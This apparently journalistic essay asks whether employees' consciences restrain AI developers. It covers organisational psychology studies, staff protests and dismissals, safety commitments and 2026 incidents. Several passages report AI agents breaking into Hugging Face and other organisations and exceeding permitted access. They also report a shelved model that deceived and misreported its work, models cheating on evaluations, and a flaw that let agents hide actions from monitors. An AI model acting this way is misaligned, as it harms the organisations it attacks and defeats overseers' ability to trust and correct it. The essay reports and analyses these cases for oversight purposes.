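Role morality and slowly changing standards both contributed to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how the decision to launch was made. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. In 1981 engineers found a damaged ring after a flight. They studied the damage and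 concluded there was still a margin of safety, so the flights continued. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it seem more normal. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in the cold weather forecast for the morning. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers discussed it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch. Vaughan thought the managers had followed their organisations' rules and accepted a risk they had spent years learning to accept, rather than knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Stronger consciences might not have helped, because these managers did not believe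 they were doing anything wrong.

Money can also discourage employees from looking for problems, since someone whose shares will be worth millions if the next model sells has an interest in believing that it is safe. Companies can also use pay to keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back equity that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

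Conscientious people may also leave. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a rushed release. If 10 of them resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who would not refuse, it will have half as many objectors next time, although nobody has changed their mind. Selection can also bring conscientious people in, as Amodei claims happens when candidates choose Anthropic for its safety practices.

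### Experiments on bankers, markets and groups

After a scandal, it is hard to tell whether a workplace made people dishonest or attracted dishonest people. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, separated the two possibilities with an experiment on 128 employees of a large international bank, who averaged 11.5 years in banking. They asked some employees, chosen at random, about their jobs and the others about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing in advance which side would win $20 on each toss. The researchers could not tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average about 50% wins.

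The employees who had answered questions about leisure reported 51.6% wins, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2%, as would happen if they reported about one losing toss in six as a win. The questions were assigned at random, so the bank's choice of recruits cannot explain the difference. Another 80 employees from other financial institutions behaved much like those at the bank, according to the South China Morning Post. Cohn and colleagues found no such effect among students or people from other industries, and concluded that the culture of banking weakened the norm of honesty.

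The effect did not appear in two other banks. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran the coin game with 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia. Inverse reports that some of them cheated after thinking about their jobs, but not enough for the result to be statistically significant. Rahwan and colleagues advised policymakers to be cautious about applying the original finding to other populations.

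Both results may be right. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*. Cohn's team replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers in. This most naturally suggests that some banks' cultures make people less honest and others' do not. If so, knowing that a company employs ordinary people does little to help predict how they will behave there.

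Markets might also weaken moral standards. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young laboratory mouse. Laboratories would otherwise have killed these surplus mice, so the experiment saved some of them. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. Other participants traded in pairs, where a buyer and a seller could split €20 if they agreed to let a mouse die. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, as were 76% of sellers in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

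But the traders had ten rounds in which they could give in, while the people who decided alone chose only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the difference in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). When they also gave people outside a market repeated choices, those people's standards slipped too, so repetition rather than trading seems to have caused the decline. This is a concern for companies, where the same temptation can return every quarter.

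Studies of whether competition makes people behave less morally have reached conflicting results, partly because their experimental designs differ. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues collected 45 designs from different research teams and randomly assigned more than 18,000 online participants to them. Across all the designs, competition had a small harmful effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect that size, someone who faced competition would behave worse than someone who did not about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The effect varied a great deal between designs, so a team that ran only one could easily have found a large harm or none.

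These results only weakly support the idea that competition corrupts people, but the pessimists' argument about AI companies does not depend on that idea. In the race model, competition makes caution a greater disadvantage, so a company might cut its safety tests even if its employees' values did not change.

Talking to other people had a much larger effect. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018), in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?*, showed 273 participants a video of a die roll and paid them according to the number they reported. Of those who reported alone, 62% lied. Others first chatted by computer in groups of three. When all three members had to report the same number to get paid, 90% of the groups lied. When each member reported separately and gained nothing from the others' lies, 86% still lied. The groups came up with more arguments for lying than for honesty, and talking changed what people thought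 the norm was.

Because the researchers assign people to conditions at random, these experiments can show that a feature of a situation changes behaviour, but not how large the effect would be in a firm. Someone who lies about a die takes a few euros from a research budget, and she won't lose her job for telling the truth. An engineer who hides a failed safety test may endanger strangers, but reporting it may end her career. A firm also has years to shape its staff, while the law and professional standards influence them in other directions. The games do suggest that honesty depends heavily on the setting. Most people lied about the die even when alone, whereas the bankers who had just been thinking about their leisure time were honest on average.

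### How staff can restrain a company

Employees who object to something their company does can refuse to work on it, resign, organise or tell outsiders. Refusal works best when the company cannot quickly find someone else to do the job. When an employee resigns, the company loses a skilled worker and may attract publicity, but it also has one fewer objector on staff. Organising makes the threat of refusal or resignation stronger, because a thousand engineers are much harder to replace than one.

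In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew its contract. The protest changed what Google did, although the Pentagon found other contractors. Employees do not always push for caution. In 2023 OpenAI's staff helped Altman defeat the board that had dismissed him.

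The best evidence about whether employees expose wrongdoing comes from fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices company accounts. Employees are more likely to see fraud than auditors or the commission, even though both have a duty to look for it.

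Among employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their responsibilities significantly. Rewards encouraged employees to speak up. Under US law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, generally between 15% and 30%. In health care, where companies receive a lot of public money, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Conscience presumably moved many of these people, but more of them seem to have acted on it when speaking up was less likely to ruin them.

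An employee of an AI developer is in a harder position than most of the employees in that study. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe may not know of any law her employer has broken, whereas someone who can show that the accounts are false can name one. She may also be unable to make her case without revealing trade secrets, and there may be no recovered money for her to get a share of.

### What employees of AI companies did in 2026

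In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. One version has 1,171 signatories, and more people signed later. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then an OpenAI researcher, put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier developers' staff. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

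The employees had the support of some of management. Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded warmly, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

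The statement is good evidence that many people inside these companies are worried, and weaker evidence that they would refuse an order. Signing carried little risk when the boss had signed too. It may still have been useful, because a company that might hold back if its rivals did needs evidence that they are willing to. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a rival, Thinking Machines, signed for roughly that reason. In Kocher and colleagues' experiment, group discussions spread excuses for lying. Such discussions could presumably spread objections too, if someone was willing to raise them.

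Other employees left, including Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic and announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged researchers still at the laboratories to "call for different conditions". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

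On 14 September Bilal Chughtai announced that he had resigned from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety. He wanted the companies to coordinate and end what he called a "manic race", according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*. Mediafax's *IA „ne-ar putea ucide pe toți* (2026) reports that he had worked at DeepMind only until July, although his announcement looked like a response to Coxon's. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that his former colleague Josh Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI and joined METR. Engels's move weakened DeepMind's safety team but strengthened an outside organisation that checks the companies.

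Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. According to a CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva (2026) republished, he did so after researchers had left his company and voiced their fears. The resignations may have hurried him, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because he had already signed the July statement and his company had disclosed its own models' break-ins that month.

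Coxon was partly reacting to METR's report on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The report shocked him, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR's main technical contact inside OpenAI for that investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* identifies them as Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had posted publicly about the dangers of AI. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

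OpenAI began looking for a leak after The Information published a story on 1 September about the design of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, was the source, and they asked to see the three employees' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Hindustan Times reports that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints a statement in which OpenAI said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

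The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning.

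Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she immediately reported the one sensitive message she had opened by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, though thezvi acknowledges that it may have legal and ethical reasons not to, and the researchers' denials are just as hard to check. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI enforced a real rule more eagerly against people who had become a nuisance. An earlier dispute makes some observers more suspicious. In April 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming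 document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals may discourage others from speaking. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to talk and worry that the company will search their phones. He is not a neutral witness, but some people at OpenAI have probably become more careful. The three researchers asked the company for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its employees, because people would no longer have to guess what might get them fired.

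An earlier warning may be better evidence of how much conscience can achieve inside a company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October about the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees recognised the danger and told people who could have acted, but the executives put the release schedule first.

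### If AI systems do the work

Employees can restrain a company only as long as it needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes and fight in its army has to keep them reasonably content, whatever its leaders want. Similarly, a company has to offer its workers tasks they are willing to do. If AI systems take over the work, people lose this influence. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each replacement makes sense to the manager who orders it.

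The need for workers may have protected people less in the past than this argument implies. Slave owners depended completely on their slaves' labour, and DuPont needed its staff throughout the decades when it polluted. But free workers can at least quit or reveal what they know, and a secret becomes harder to keep as more workers learn it.

Suppose a company wants to hide a failed safety test, and each person who knows about the failure is equally likely to speak out, regardless of what the others do. The table shows the chance that at least one of them speaks out.

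| People who know | If each has a 5% chance of speaking out | If each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 92% | More than 99% |

Colleagues influence one another, so fifty employees may give less protection than fifty people deciding independently. Even so, a company that needs two people for a job that once took fifty has a much better chance of keeping it secret.

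Anthropic's own figures suggest that the change could come quickly. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure.

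People supervised the work that Claude led, so these figures do not mean that Claude runs a quarter of the company. An engineer who has to approve code can refuse even if she wrote none of it. But she will probably understand it less well, and Anthropic will need fewer engineers like her. If the trend continues, the people left in an AI company may mostly be its founders, directors and senior managers. They have consciences too, but they also tend to have the largest financial stake in the next release. The company would still be "made of people", but it would have lost most of those who might have refused to carry out a bad order.

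Developers could train AI systems to refuse instead. Anthropic says it is trying to do this with Claude in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how the model should think and behave. Anthropic notes there that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials. It wants Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, as some soldiers and officials would, even if Anthropic makes the request.

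Copies of one AI model do not judge independently, so fifty of them would be a weaker check on a company than fifty employees. For now, Anthropic also tells Claude to almost never report misconduct to outsiders without permission, because it does not think the model's judgement is good enough yet. This is sensible for a system that could repeat a false accusation thousands of times, but it means Claude can refuse to take part in wrongdoing without being able to expose it.

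The greater weakness is that the developer controls whether the model refuses. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced when the models broke into Hugging Face. Testing dangerous abilities is a legitimate reason to reduce refusals, but a company could also do it for a bad reason. A company has much less control over an employee's conscience. OpenAI could dismiss Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but they published their concerns a week later. Retraining a model that objects leaves no former employee to make the objection public.

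## What AI developers have done when the choice was theirs

By the end of 2026, AI companies had made enough voluntary promises and costly decisions for outsiders to compare what they did with what they had said. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because they publish more about themselves than most rivals do.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen AI companies made the same eight voluntary promises to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The White House set no penalty for breaking the promises and created no way to check whether companies kept them.

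In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the promises' own wording. One test was whether a company lets only relevant staff access its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company passed a test only if it had published evidence of compliance by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed 76% of the time, and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

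OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 tests, or 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The sixteen companies averaged 53%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13%. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none of the other five passed all three tests, so the average can't be higher than 21%. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure can be right.

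A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence of keeping a promise, though it may still have kept it. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and describing security measures in detail might help thieves. The scoring was generous in other ways. Companies that made no images or audio passed the watermarking tests for them. Meta passed on protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't measure what the companies would have done without the promises.

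### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is newer and harsher. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven academics and advocates to grade nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The panel judged the companies by what it thought safety required rather than by what they had promised.

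| Company | Overall grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | D- | F | F |
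| Mistral | F | Not graded | D- | F | F |

The last column covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival. Every company scored lower on this than on sharing information, which costs them much less. The panel also marked the leading companies down for weakening their earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

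OpenAI could score 83% in one study and a C in the other because Wang and colleagues gave credit for taking a step, while the panel judged whether the steps were enough. The panel's grades are averages of seven reviewers' opinions, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The institute also rewards companies for answering its survey, which four of the nine did not do.

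Both exercises depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Testing the models directly avoids this problem, though it measures the products rather than the decisions behind them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on tests of this kind that the start-up Gray Swan published in December. One measured how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But other Google models ranked first at resisting hidden malicious instructions, so a company's record can look quite different depending on which risk the tester chooses.

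### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares AI developers' conduct with their published safety frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's complaints against four companies.

The complaint against OpenAI concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project says this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording of this requirement ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and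 internal experts had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

This dispute has legal consequences because SB 53, the California law that makes developers follow their own frameworks, had just taken effect. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write the plan they have to follow.

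Google promised in its framework to re-evaluate a model after a "material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but has not proved it.

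The case against xAI is simpler because xAI had set itself a numerical limit. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Nothing in Gallagher's account suggests the limit had such an exception, and a coding model that lies about its work can do a lot of damage.

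The Midas Project complains that Anthropic wrote a second, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect, but it doesn't accuse the company of breaking a rule. The detailed promises stayed in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where the law could not enforce them. In a reply to critics that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic promised so little in the legal framework that it may never be caught breaking it.

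These allegations come from a campaign group, and only the one against xAI describes something close to a clear breach. But OpenAI, Google and xAI each settled a doubtful question about its own rules in favour of releasing the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has explained how this can happen without dishonesty. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because it could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

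The same question arose in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Johnston and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who both thought the models involved had reached "critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards before work on such a model can continue. The first model OpenAI rated critical was GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September.

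### OpenAI's pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI has also accepted delays that no law required. Axios reported in August that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It paused again in September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, using them internally.

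OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, after cutting its training systems off from the internet and having teams of agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause seems to have been short. It lasted at most eleven days if the incident happened on 20 September, as the Press Trust of India reported, but the NDTV report dates the incident to 2 September.

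Both pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own safeguards. A company deserves some credit for pausing after a failure, but pausing at a warning sign, before anything has failed, is better evidence of its character. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to that, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any customer had used the model.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this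 a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company would presumably have liked to present a new model.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some sales, but not for long. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's newest model on one index of capability, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. The shelved model's faults would also have bothered paying customers. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy its files does not want it to delete some and then deny it. Even a company with no interest in safety might have held the model back because it was a poor product.

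OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes more lasting changes. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases, but doesn't say by how much.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, not in response to an accident. The start moved from November to January, according to the passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic says it will wait longer if it needs to.

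Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a sceptical technology blog, points out that outsiders cannot check the delay directly, because they did not see the original date and will not see training begin. But the post also gives the best reason to believe Amodei. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it could have faced legal trouble if that statement was false.

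The prospectus described the delay as a business risk, whereas Amodei's essay described it as an example of responsible conduct, and both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, but the essay may have had little to do with it, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic also kept selling new models, including two released on 9 November. Part of the delay serves the company's own interests, because its model weights are among the most valuable things that could be stolen from it.

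Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is harder to assess, because research on safety, security and alignment is exempt and the company decides which projects qualify for the exemption. For example, an engineer who uses the model to find faults in a training program might be making the next model safer, more capable or both.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year. In February it had its first Mythos-class models, which were extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. Mowshowitz, in *AI #163*, thought that releasing Mythos at once would probably have broken the internet. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software first, and did not release models of that class generally until June, a long delay when the leading companies are so close together. Amodei says the company probably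 lost much of a lead of several months as a result.

Even here, other motives are possible. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals and banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, and the government might have shut the model down. But a company that cared only about the next quarter might have accepted those risks and released the model for the revenue.

### Business lost over a principle

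The best-known case of a developer losing business over a principle is Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, now called the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused because it was worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract.

According to Mowshowitz in *AI #159*, the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from systems across the government. Anthropic challenged both measures in court, arguing that the government was punishing it for protected speech. Amodei later said that the company's stance could have seriously damaged its future.

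The damage was smaller than he feared. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $19 billion at the end of February to more than $30 billion in early April, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the dispute. Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* says that Claude became the most downloaded app on Apple's App Store and that many people deleted ChatGPT. By April relations with the White House were improving, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #165*. But Anthropic could not have counted on any of this when it refused. We have to judge its motives by what it expected to lose, and a dispute with the government that regulates and buys AI looked very dangerous.

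The principle was also narrow. The American military continued to use Claude in its campaign against Iran. When an interviewer asked Amodei about an air strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know whether Claude had been used. He added that such use would not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision. Despite Anthropic's refusal, members of the institute's panel criticised its "questionable military engagements".

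Amodei has named other cases in which Anthropic gave up revenue. Its filters against biological weapons also block many legitimate questions from biologists, and he says rivals use this to win customers. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through third countries, and he believes no other frontier developer goes as far. The filters are the better evidence of concern for outsiders, because biologists notice when Claude refuses their questions, while the people the filters protect will probably never know.

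Amodei wrote his list in reply to Calvin, who had listed evidence to show that Anthropic behaves like any other ambitious company. Calvin cited its enormous purchases of computing power, its weakening of its safety policy, and a draft bill it had sent to Congress that would have overridden important parts of state AI laws. Amodei called the purchases ordinary business, defended the policy change, and agreed that the company could have handled the bill better. Both lists can be accurate, since a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still fight hard for its commercial interests.

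### When companies disclosed their incidents

A developer whose models harm a real organisation in a test has to decide whether to warn it quickly. A quick warning lets the organisation repair the damage but makes the developer look careless.

OpenAI could not choose whether to reveal the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face found it first. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. The public broadcaster KQED notes that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's delay looks more like a failure to monitor the agents than an attempt to hide what they had done.

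On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that one model had also published malicious software, which ran on 15 systems. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face affair prompted Anthropic to review its old tests, or to publish what it already knew.

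Anthropic then wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show that its models had bad goals. It later withdrew this claim, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the letter better. A badly configured test can explain how a model could reach a real company's computers, but not why it attacked them.

In June, one of OpenAI's models also got into a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not report this to the Australian government until 10 September. Whether the company was hiding something depends on when it found out. It had been reviewing its models' past activity since July, so it may have discovered the access shortly before reporting it. If it had known since June, it waited nearly three months to tell the government.

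By late October, that review had led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number is alarming, but disclosing it also shows candour, because many of the organisations might never have found out otherwise. A company that never checked its records would have had nothing to report and would look safer, so it would be a mistake to rank developers by the number of incidents they disclose.

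### How hard it is to infer a motive

Most of these choices were not completely free. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline because it thought users could get round their safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, officials had first called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut a model down. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei was right. OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government asked it to, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*. Someone who saw only the release dates might have credited OpenAI with being careful. Companies that expect such orders may also hold a model back voluntarily to avoid one.

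Restraint can also be good publicity. Grande (2026) reports for the legal news service Law360 that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' pauses when they called for stricter rules. A company that wants customers, recruits and legislators to see it as careful may gain more from a six-week delay than it loses.

A rough calculation shows how much a single costly act should affect our opinion of a company. Suppose we start out thinking the company is equally likely to be conscientious or merely calculating, and that a conscientious company would hold back a certain model 90% of the time. The table shows how confident we should be that the company is conscientious if it holds the model back.

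| Chance that a calculating company would also hold it back | Our confidence that the company is conscientious |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% |

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra probably belongs near the top of the table, because the model's faults would have annoyed customers. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms belongs lower, since few self-interested companies would have picked that fight. These placements are judgement calls, and a cynic could argue that Anthropic was protecting its ability to recruit.

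Amodei might answer that his company has made many sacrifices, and that they are stronger evidence together than any one is alone. If it made five, each of which a calculating company would have made 60% of the time, and the five were independent, our confidence would rise to about 88%. But they are probably not independent. A calculating company that had decided to build a reputation for caution might have made all five for that reason, and then we would learn little from the fifth that we had not learned from the first. Amodei also chose the examples himself, so Calvin's list is a useful corrective.

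Undiscovered misconduct matters too. If each breach of a safety promise had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, a company that had committed three would still have a 51% chance of a clean public record. Even the developer may not notice some incidents. In October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the repairs.

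### What would tell conscience from calculation

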